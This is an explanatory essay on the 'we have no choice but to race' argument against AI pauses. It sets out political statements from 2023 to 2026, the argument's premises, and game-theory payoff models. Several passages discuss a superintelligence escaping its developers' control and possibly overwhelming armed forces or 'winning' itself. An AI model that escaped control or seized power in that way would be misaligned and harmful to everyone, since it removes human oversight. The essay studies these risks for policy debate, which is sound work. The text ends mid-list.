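# The "we have no choice but to race" argument against AI pauses: its structure and hidden premises

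## What the argument says and who makes it

The racing argument is the claim that a country or company must not pause its development of artificial intelligence (AI), because a worse actor would carry on and take the lead. Many people who make this argument grant that AI could do enormous harm, and conclude that it is better for them to control it than for a rival to.

In the usual version, an American makes the argument and the rival is China. In September 2026, the heads of three leading American AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called for slower AI development. President Donald Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson responded by pointing to China.

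"Worse" can mean worse for the nation or worse for the world. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) separates a claim about self-interest, that this nation will be safer and richer if it wins, from a moral claim, that the world will be much better off if it does. The moral claim is stronger because it must also hold for people outside the winning country. Johnson's appeals to the security of American families are about self-interest, while appeals to "the free world" also make the moral claim.

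### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI at least as capable as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it more strictly, as AI that at least matches the most competent human in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains.

A country or company is racing when it makes decisions about AI development mainly to beat a rival, and is less cautious as a result. Building AI quickly because customers will pay for it is not racing in this sense. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum derive two rules from a policy of racing: avoid anything that slows one's own most advanced work, whether law or voluntary restraint, and try to slow the rival's. They describe the prize as a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for superiority great enough to achieve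 complete world domination.

People on both sides of the dispute use "pause" for different proposals. In a unilateral pause, one actor stops advancing its most capable AI while its rivals remain free to continue. In a mutual pause, the leading actors all stop under an agreement, with or without verification. In a limited slowdown, a leader slows by no more than its lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability.

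The warning that a rival will take the lead applies to a unilateral pause that lasts longer than the lead. It does not apply to a mutual pause that both sides keep, because neither gains on the other, so anyone who opposes a mutual pause on these grounds must also argue that the other side would cheat. It also does not apply to a limited slowdown, defined as one that ends before the rival catches up. Opponents of a limited slowdown must argue that the lead is too short to give any of it up, or that nobody can measure it well enough to slow down safely.

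### The argument in use, 2023 to 2026

In early 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, answered that the United States had to stay ahead of China throughout. Even if American firms were sure to reach economically transformative AI first, they argued, any period in which China led might tempt Xi Jinping to move against Taiwan before China lost its advantage. They allowed one exception, for the case where "existential safety concerns" become overwhelming. The letter's request covered every laboratory, so it was closer to a mutual pause than to the American one that worried Prasad and Welch.

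Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the version that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take to capture the essence of the view. It appears in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade and to let whoever has it disarm their rivals. If AI systems also take over AI research and speed it up (an intelligence explosion), a lead of months might be enough. He thinks China could compete by building power and data centres faster than America and by stealing the key algorithms. "The free world must prevail over the authoritarian powers in this race," he writes. He admits that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends and that it might behave responsibly with such power, but he is unwilling to rely on that.

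Official bodies quickly took up the language. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress in its 2024 report to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. In July 2025 the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan and declared it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects similar remarks from senior members of the administration. Vice President JD Vance feared that if America paused to work on safety, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI from the People's Republic of China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, ordering AI into a range of military systems, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act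 as its makers and users intend.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, replied on 27 October that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". *The Selfish Moratorium*, from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, quotes that line as a precise statement of the logic and then disputes it.

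The Statement names no country, and a prohibition would give China an advantage only if China were outside it. At least one signatory had a global prohibition in mind. *The Perpetual Technological Cage* gives that signatory's reason for signing, which was that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but only some would share the gains. Pethokoukis may well think a global prohibition is impossible, but that would be a separate claim that needs its own evidence. His institute has continued on the same theme, publishing a commentary titled "Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad" on 15 September 2026. Six days later, in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) attributed the calls for a permanent ban to an aversion to risk and disruption.

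By then President Trump was making the argument himself. On 13 September, at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he told reporters that America was ahead of China and ought to stay ahead, because "whoever wins with AI wins". He allowed that guardrails were possible, but *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, according to CBS News in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

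Johnson told CNN on the 13th that "China will overlap us" if the government steps in (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he said that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). A few days before, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had said that if there are going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots."

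Trump and Cruz make slightly different arguments. If the dangers "won't happen", as Trump says, there is no reason to pause, and competition with China only adds a commercial and military reason to hurry. Cruz grants the danger, at least for the sake of the joke, but still favors building. His is the racing argument proper, and it is harder to defend. Its defenders have to show that a dangerous technology in American hands is better than every available alternative, and Cruz compares it with only one.

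Polls suggest that most Americans have different priorities. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that September, 55 percent supported slowing AI development, and respondents put safe development above global competitiveness by a wide margin, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?*

Trump repeated his position on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, China, saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls super intelligence. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) explained in *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* that this is his administration's preferred name for all AI. He also said that "we have to be very careful". According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed during the visit that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, though VOA noted in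 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that neither government put this in a written statement. Trump had apparently accepted one mutual limit on AI, despite rejecting international control of it in general.

### Three uses of the argument

People use the argument to oppose a unilateral pause, any pause at all, or ordinary regulation. They would need quite different evidence for each.

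The argument is most plainly used against a unilateral pause. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described it as a permanent ban on superintelligence alongside a renewed demand for a pause on advanced AI. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, replied in a statement from ITIF (2026) that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". Sanders had asked online for a global pause, but Castro's objection applies because an act of Congress cannot bring one about by itself.

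Several people accept the argument for this use only. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed the bill as a permanent, unilateral ban but thought a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, might be necessary. Beall (2025) told a House committee that America would out-compete China commercially and militarily, but also that nobody can win the superintelligence race, only survive it. He wanted a narrow dialogue with Beijing and, if verification proved workable, "maybe" a deal, so for someone in this position the racing argument is a reason to negotiate.

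To count against every pause, including mutual ones, the argument needs the further claim that no agreement would hold. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, simply asserts that there is "little promise" that China or other adversaries would abide by international rules. AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* argues against "a unilateral halt" but illustrates the danger with the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons and continued its programmes. Because the Soviet Union was breaking an agreement, the example is relevant to mutual pauses rather than unilateral ones.

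Aschenbrenner gives the fullest reasoning. He calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", because two governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that if they fell months behind, they might never catch up. Each would be tempted to break out of the treaty in secret and would expect the other to try.

Aschenbrenner does, however, accept some kinds of delay. He thinks it may be necessary to stop for perhaps six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure of safety, and he wants the United States to have a large lead so that it can "cash in" part of it. With a two-year lead, the country could pause for six months and still be eighteen months ahead. With a two-month lead, it would have no room to pause, and he expects both sides would rush. He therefore argues for racing now partly to make a limited slowdown possible later.

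People stretch the argument furthest when they use it against ordinary regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI has told the US government that rules on the use of copyrighted material would damage America's prospects against China. In 2025 the head of a technology trade group called a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws "important in the race against China". Cruz, announcing a Senate hearing that May, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. In late September 2026 Johnson used the argument against both a pause and heavy regulation, saying that the country needed neither a moratorium nor a move to "hyper regulate", because "we'll lose the race to China".

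People who use the argument this way don't compare the delay a rule would cause with the length of the lead. A duty to report safety tests might delay a developer by some days, which can hand China the lead only if the lead is about that short. Other rules could cause much longer delays, and the objection to those might be sound. Arbel and Tokson complain that people who frame AI as a race skip this comparison and treat deregulation as a necessity, when for every other technology, from prescription drugs to cars, we weigh costs and benefits.

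Johnson's own position shows the difficulty. He told reporters that AI companies can regulate themselves and that "If they want to slow it down, they should." But a slowdown delays the country by the same number of months whether companies choose it or Congress orders it. A defender could reply that companies can speed up again as soon as China catches up, while a statute takes time to repeal. That is a fair point about who should control a slowdown, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that America can't risk slowing down.

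### The same argument between companies

The argument has the same form when the rival is a competing laboratory instead of China. In this version, if one company stops, a less careful one will take the lead and build the same technology anyway. The definitions allow for this, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a company, as well as a state, may gain a decisive strategic advantage.

In one respect the case for not stopping alone is stronger here, because leads between companies are short. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. Arbel and Tokson, who give both examples, conclude that a company that speeds up also speeds up its competitors, because each advance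 shows them what works, which is awkward for anyone who wants to race.

Companies also have an option that states lack. American laboratories answer to one government, which could slow them all at once. They could also agree among themselves on how fast to work, but competitors who do this risk breaking antitrust law. For that reason Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked Washington in September 2026 for an antitrust waiver so that rival companies could coordinate on safety. He also committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same day that his company would match it. This is weak evidence that restraint by one company can lead another to show restraint, since admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than pausing. Stanciuc reports that in July 1,134 employees of AI laboratories had signed a letter asking the government to build the means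 to pace development. That is a sensible request from people who think their own employer cannot safely stop alone.

If the government granted it, the argument that American companies must race each other would lose most of its force. A careful American company would no longer need to fear careless domestic rivals, only foreign ones. Amodei still accepts the argument about foreign rivals. CBS News reports that he wants democracies to hold as large a lead over autocracies as they can "to give us the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively".

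## The argument set out premise by premise

Most speakers give the racing argument in a sentence or two. In full, it has seven premises and a conclusion ("we" are the speaker's own side, usually the United States):

1. Someone can build superintelligence fairly soon.
2. Superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The rival is one rational player that wants this advantage.
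4. The rival will race whatever we do.
5. The winner will control what it builds.
6. Our winning is much better than the rival's winning, for the world as well as for us.
7. The only options are to race and to stop alone.

Therefore, we must race.

If the first two premises are true, someone will soon be able to dominate everyone else. If the next two are also true, the rival is seeking that power and we can't persuade it to stop, so the winner will be either the rival or us. The winner will be able to do what it wants with its AI, and we would use it better than the rival would. If we stopped alone, the rival would win, and we have no third option, so we must race.

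The conclusion follows only if the winner is certain, or nearly certain, to stay in control of its AI. If the winner has even a ten percent chance of losing control, anyone making the argument has to weigh that chance against how likely the rival is to win and how bad that would be. Many defenders admit there is such a chance, so they need this comparison as well as the seven premises.

### Which premises people state

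Defenders usually state explicitly that the rival is racing and that its victory would be terrible. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Wang's case is that a race is under way, that China is an existential threat to American democracy, and that America must win at all costs. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance in AI the "single greatest risk" of the technology. Anthropic writes in its scenarios for 2028 that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment."

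The more careful defenders, such as Aschenbrenner, also say that superintelligence is near and will be decisive. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats that phrase as a milder wording of the same assumption.

People rarely state the other three premises. Anyone who says that "China will not stop" treats China as a single agent. Trump assumes that the winner will be a country when he says "whoever wins with AI wins", but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a superintelligence that escaped control might itself win. People who compare racing only with stopping unilaterally seldom say that they have left out other options.

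Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, found similar gaps in Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, where Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would put democracies at risk of military domination. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's warning an "incomplete link chain", a term from competitive debating. Amodei does not say which capabilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long, or how a somewhat better model would lead to military victory.

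Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control but assuming that it will obey governments when he discusses China. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk creating misaligned AI, and that even if they avoided this, they could still dominate democracies. He does, however, expect American companies to stay in control, saying that they are "carefully preventing" the same risks, and his argument depends heavily on that being true.

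### Three published reconstructions

At least three groups of critics have tried to list the argument's assumptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four: AGI is technically feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some other actor is racing or is likely to race.

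Defenders also make three other arguments. AGI would bring great benefits, so it is better to have them early. Alignment research may need more capable AI, both to study and to do some of the work. And an intelligence explosion would make AGI and the decisive advantage arrive sooner. The first two would be reasons to build quickly even if China did not exist, so a defender who relies on them is making a general case for speed, not for racing a rival.

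Katzke and Futerman need only two assumptions. One is that superintelligence gives the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage. They say this requires a sudden leap in military capability, since other states could keep up with a gradual rise, and a system that can defeat a nuclear power's threat to retaliate. The other assumption is that states are rational, put their own survival first and know what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions without arguing for them, then argue that racing is extremely dangerous if both are true. A defender of racing would find it hard to respond by rejecting either assumption, because that would also remove much of the reason to race.

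Mateusz, writing for the research organisation Convergence Analysis in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, sets out four theses:

- It is possible to develop AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to get that advantage first.
- The United States can build such AI in present circumstances, soon enough to justify the investment.
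- Trying to build it is America's best bet for making its values prevail, even if rivals react with hostility.

Mateusz complains that people debate only the last of these premises. The first and third are worth separating because Aschenbrenner could be right about what superintelligence can do but wrong about whether America can have it in time.

The three reconstructions treat the rival differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat whether China is racing as an empirical question. Katzke and Futerman argue from theory that a rational state that understands superintelligence has a motive to race for it. Mateusz's fourth thesis does not require China to be racing, since it allows for America to start the race and provoke the others. Mateusz adds that defenders more commonly say China would race anyway. This is the stronger claim in premise 4, and none of the three lists requires it.

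None of them lists control as a separate assumption either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include it in their assumption that a decisive advantage goes to whoever is "successfully controlling AGI". Mateusz defines the AI in question as the kind through which the United States might gain the advantage, which already implies that the United States controls it. A reader could accept every item on either list without noticing the assumption of control, so it is better to make it a separate premise.

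The claim that there are only two options appears only indirectly, in Mateusz's "best bet". If racing is the best bet, it must be better than stopping alone, and also better than negotiating, slowing down a little or deterring the other side. A defender can compare racing with each of these or show that none of them is available. Premise 7 is the claim that none of them is available, with no reason given.

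### Self-interest and morality

The moral version of the argument needs all of premise 6, while the self-interested version needs only the part about us. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concentrate on the self-interested version because it is "less demanding".

The other side can make the self-interested version of the argument too. If Americans should race because Chinese dominance would be bad for America, then Chinese leaders should race because American dominance would be bad for China, which helps explain why a rival might race. The moral version can be true of at most one side, though both may believe it. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* suggests that something like this happens between companies, where each laboratory's leader may think that only he can handle the power well.

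Defenders often move from one version to the other. Mateusz reports that when someone asks who would benefit from American supremacy, the usual answer is American, Western or democratic values, or sometimes humanity. An Indian or a Brazilian could accept "humanity" as an answer but reject "American values".

Morality also changes how bad it is to lose control. On the theory of states that Katzke and Futerman use, total subjection to an enemy and human extinction are equally bad, because the state is finished either way. A person who cares about humanity must consider extinction worse. Katzke and Futerman recall the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would burn off the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run any chance of ending mankind. The moral version of the argument therefore increases both the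 possible gain and the possible loss, but defenders who speak for "the free world" tend to mention only the gain.

### Three meanings of "no choice"

People who say we have no choice but to race can mean that racing is the dominant strategy, the one that is better for us whether or not our rival races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports this as the main objection to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both states might be better off if both stopped, but each gains by continuing, even when both can see that the result may be a catastrophe.

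If racing is dominant, we don't need to predict what the rival will do, and premise 4 is unnecessary. Someone who says "we must race because China will" is making a weaker claim, that racing is the best reply to racing, and could consistently stop if China stopped. Which claim is right depends on how good or bad each outcome is. Defenders who insist that China will never stop may believe that racing is dominant, but what they say supports only the weaker claim.

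"No choice" can also mean that racing has the higher expected value, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probability. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it and a 10 percent chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and then either dominate America or lose control. It considers all these disasters equally bad, so it builds superintelligence, preferring a 10 percent chance of disaster to a 20 percent chance.

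A defender who argues from expected value does not have to show that the rival will certainly race, since in this example China probably won't build superintelligence. But the answer can change if human extinction is worse than Chinese dominance. Suppose that it is three times as bad, and that China would also lose control one time in ten. Building gives a 10 percent chance of losing control. Holding back gives a 2 percent chance of China losing control and an 18 percent chance of Chinese dominance. If Chinese dominance counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm is 0.30 from building and 0.24 from holding back, so the United States should hold back. The two options are equally bad when losing control is 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well, so it is odd to say that there is "no choice".

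The last meaning is that nobody is able to stop. *Being Against Handoverism*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints a remark by Ruxandra Teslo, who had told a reporter that some of the people building AI want an external force to stop them but feel that they can't stop on their own. This is one observer's impression, though it fits the letter in which laboratory employees asked the government for the means to pace development.

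If stopping were literally impossible, telling people to race would be as pointless as telling them to pause. People usually mean that one company cannot stop the others, though a government could. The people involved can also change their minds. In thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz complained that Amodei had said "flat out that others will go ahead regardless" in an earlier essay. By September 2026, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down. Wang, who had bought the advertisement about winning the AI war, became Meta's chief AI officer. In late 2026, he urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

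### What is left without each premise

Premise 1 is that someone can build superintelligence fairly soon. Without it, there is only ordinary competition over technology, with no prize to race for, much less to fear, and so less reason to pause. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that estimates have since moved closer. Roussel and colleagues point out that nobody is certain superintelligence is possible at all. But supporters and opponents of racing mostly agree that it could come soon, so premise 1 is granted from here on.

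Bauschard argues for keeping up even if superintelligence is not decisive, because democracies need good cyber defences and, if China builds better drones, America needs drones that can counter them. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs a finish line, which is why "there is no GDP race". They also note that losing would be much less frightening if the loser could catch up later. It would be hard to justify a serious risk of catastrophe for a temporary lead. Mateusz adds that two countries that wrongly believed in a decisive advantage could race into a standoff like the nuclear one and both end up worse off than before.

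Even if the rival is not a single rational player, some part of it may still build superintelligence. Mateusz notes that the argument does not require the United States or China to be perfectly unified, only coherent enough to keep such a project going. Defenders can therefore rely on a weaker premise, but they can no longer argue that China will race simply because it would be rational for China to race.

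If the rival would hold back when we do, the argument supports only a conditional policy of racing if the other side races and staying able to start again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what. They deny that any opponent is like that, and they think that holding back makes the other side substantially less likely to race. Premise 4 also suggests that the rival will keep up its present speed, but even a rival determined to race could slow down when the leader does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common belief that China would carry on at about the same rate, on the grounds that Chinese laboratories learn a good deal from American models.

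Without premise 6, the moral version fails, but the self-interested one is unaffected as long as losing would still be bad for us. Someone who thinks the two possible winners are about equally good for the world should want whichever is more likely to build superintelligence safely to win, and should otherwise care very little who gets there first.

If there are more than two options, racing might be a mistake even if it is better than stopping alone. The argument then shows only that we should not stop alone for longer than our lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, holds roughly this view. He thinks that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is "reckless", and he looks for something in between. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual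 one. PauseAI, which the post treats as the most extreme group, asks mainly for an international treaty that China would also sign.

A defender could reply that a limited slowdown is possible only in theory. The researcher Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China the US would need before it could slow down. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, and that their policies implied a larger lead is always better. If no lead is large enough, those who accept a limited slowdown in principle will never allow one.

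### Decisiveness and control

If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, nobody has won, and the reasons for preferring one winner to another no longer matter. This creates a problem for the argument, because the more decisive superintelligence is, the more harm it could do if the winner is wrong about being able to control it. A system that could overwhelm the armed forces of China and Russia could also overwhelm those of the United States.

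Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a developer is to lose control, but they think it becomes more likely if superintelligence is decisive. A decisive system would have to defeat today's armed forces and every other advanced AI that existed by then, including several working together. They infer that it would probably have to improve extremely fast. The developer would then have little time to invent new methods of control, and the old ones might not work on a system so much more capable. They accept that a country could instead pull ahead slowly, but then its rivals would see defeat coming and could steal the technology or attack.

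Defenders can resist this second point more easily. Fast progress might leave the winner so far ahead that it could stop to make its AI safe without being overtaken, as Aschenbrenner hopes, or AI systems might do much of the safety research themselves. Defenders have no similar answer about how bad failure would be, and can say at most that losing to the rival would be just as bad. Roussel and colleagues built their model of the race so that the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence can exceed the benefit of a safe victory. They explain that otherwise an uncontrolled superintelligence would be no worse in the model than being subordinate to the rival. A country that really saw no difference between the two would have little to lose by taking the risk.

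Racing also makes it harder to stay in control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the odds of losing control depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. A developer who is racing has less time to train carefully and look inside the model, and a strong reason not to hold it back. The relevant chance of keeping control is therefore that of a country that is racing, which is probably lower than that of a country taking its time.

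The argument can still hold in a more modest form, in which the winner may well lose control but we are less likely to than the rival. If China were certain to build superintelligence and had a 30 percent chance of losing control of it, while the United States had a 15 percent chance even when racing, an American victory would halve the risk of losing control. This is close to what Amodei says about Chinese projects. But this form of the argument works only if China is certain, or nearly certain, to go ahead whatever the United States does. If there were only a 40 percent chance that China would build superintelligence after an American pause, the risk from China would be 12 percent, and racing would raise the risk to 15 percent.

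## When racing beats pausing: the game theory

Each country decides whether to race partly by guessing what the other will do, so giving China a fixed chance of building superintelligence is too simple. Game theory is the mathematics of such decisions. A game has players, a list of choices for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. Players prefer results with higher payoffs. In the simplest game about AI, two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. Each country faces four possible results: both hold back, it races alone, both race, or it holds back alone.

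### The prisoner's dilemma

People who call racing the dominant strategy are usually thinking of the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In the story that goes with it, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both betray than if neither does.

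Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racing argument as a game between America and China. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. America therefore does better by racing whatever China does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 2 when both could have had 3. A promise to hold back changes nothing, because each side gains by breaking it.

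Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong and correct them in three steps. Each row below gives the payoffs for one country.

| | Both hold back | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing argument | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is less decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation is worth more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

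The first correction accounts for the extra danger of a race, from loss of control to nuclear war. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, so showing only that a race is dangerous does not answer the argument. A defender can agree and still race, as long as losing to the rival is worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave aside the possibility that human extinction is much worse than domination by a rival. If it is bad enough, the payoff when both countries race drops below 0, and a country does better to hold back even when its rival races.

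The second correction comes from their doubts that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, which is true only of strict dominance. A country whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the country still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better, so a country with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back should still race.

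Only the last correction changes the advice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff for mutual restraint because countries that cooperate can reduce the risks of AI, and perhaps the risk of war. The game becomes a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Each hunter should go for the stag if the other will, and for a rabbit otherwise. Likewise, each country now prefers to match the other's choice, whether that is holding back or racing.

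On these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. That threshold is not an estimate, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters. If mutual restraint were worth 3.1 instead of 5, the order would stay the same, but the country would have to be 91 percent sure that its rival would hold back. A defender of racing can accept that the game is a stag hunt and still think that nobody could ever be that sure China would hold back.

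In all four rows, racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

### How likely a disaster has to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose their numbers to illustrate an order. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, derives that order from the chance of disaster. The post replies to Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who had written that restraint makes no sense unless that chance is "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and that anyone who fires them expects retaliation. But making a superintelligence and firing it, he argued, are "the same action", so the loser cannot retaliate.

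Let W be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control. Losing to a rival's controlled AI is exactly as bad as winning is good, so its value is −W. Let D be the harm if the winner loses control, and q the chance of that happening. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If both try, each has an even chance of finishing first. The payoffs for one country are then:

- Both hold back: 0
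- It builds alone: (1 − q)W − qD
- Both build: −qD
- It holds back alone: −(1 − q)W − qD

When both build, the chances of winning and losing cancel out and leave only the risk of disaster.

A country gains by breaking an agreement if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which is the same as saying that q is less than W/(W + D). Below that dividing line the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the line is at 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the line is at 1 percent. Ash's 50 percent is right only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. Here are the payoffs with W = 1 and D = 9, for one value of q on each side of the line:

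| Chance of disaster | Both hold back | Builds alone | Both build | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 |

If the chance of disaster is 5 percent, each side is tempted to build superintelligence alone. If it is 20 percent, a country that built superintelligence without any competition would be worse off than if nobody had.

How bad it is to lose to the rival doesn't affect where the line falls, even though fear of losing drives the racing argument. A country tempted to break an agreement is considering what it would gain as the only one building, and in that case it can't lose to its rival.

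Fear of losing matters because it raises the amount of trust a country needs. When the chance of disaster is 20 percent, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is less than 56 percent likely to build. At 11 percent, just above the line where an agreement becomes possible, the rival must be less than about 10 percent likely to build, so even a little suspicion can rule out an agreement. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the 56 percent threshold would fall to 38 percent.

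A reader of the post objected that the benefit of winning might outweigh the harm of a disaster, because the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe for its own values. If winning were three times as good as a disaster is bad, the line would be at 75 percent. The reader doubted that leaders reason like this, but suggested a more personal motive, that a leader who gets superintelligence soon might escape dying of old age. The author replied that people in government don't yet take this into account, though the heads of AI companies might.

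Under the post's payoffs, too, racing is the best reply to a rival that is certain to race. A country that joins the race gains (1 − q)W and loses nothing, because in this model only the first superintelligence matters and a second racer adds no danger.

That assumption matters and may be wrong. Suppose that the loser's AI can also escape, that each AI has an independent 20 percent chance of escaping, and that the countries draw if neither does. The chance of disaster when both build is then 36 percent. With W and D as before, a country that joins the race gets −3.24, while one that stays out gets −2.60. Staying out is better even if the rival is certain to race, and remains so as long as q is above W/D, or about 11 percent. This is an extreme case, since the two risks may not be independent and the winner might be able to stop the loser's AI. But the post's author accepts the general point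 that if a loser's AI can also cause a disaster, restraint could be each side's best choice whatever the other does.

### A leader and a laggard

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the first formal model of a careless race to superintelligence in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). The teams in the model differ in ability and choose how much care to take, and each is tempted to cut back on safety to get ahead. They are more likely to cause a disaster when they know a lot about each other's progress.

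Roussel and colleagues start from that model but reduce the choice to two options, racing and pausing. Their game has five variables:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, which is 0 when the two countries are level.
- W, which no longer means the prize, is the winner's advantage. It runs from 0 to 1, and a country that loses safely gets 1 − W.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.
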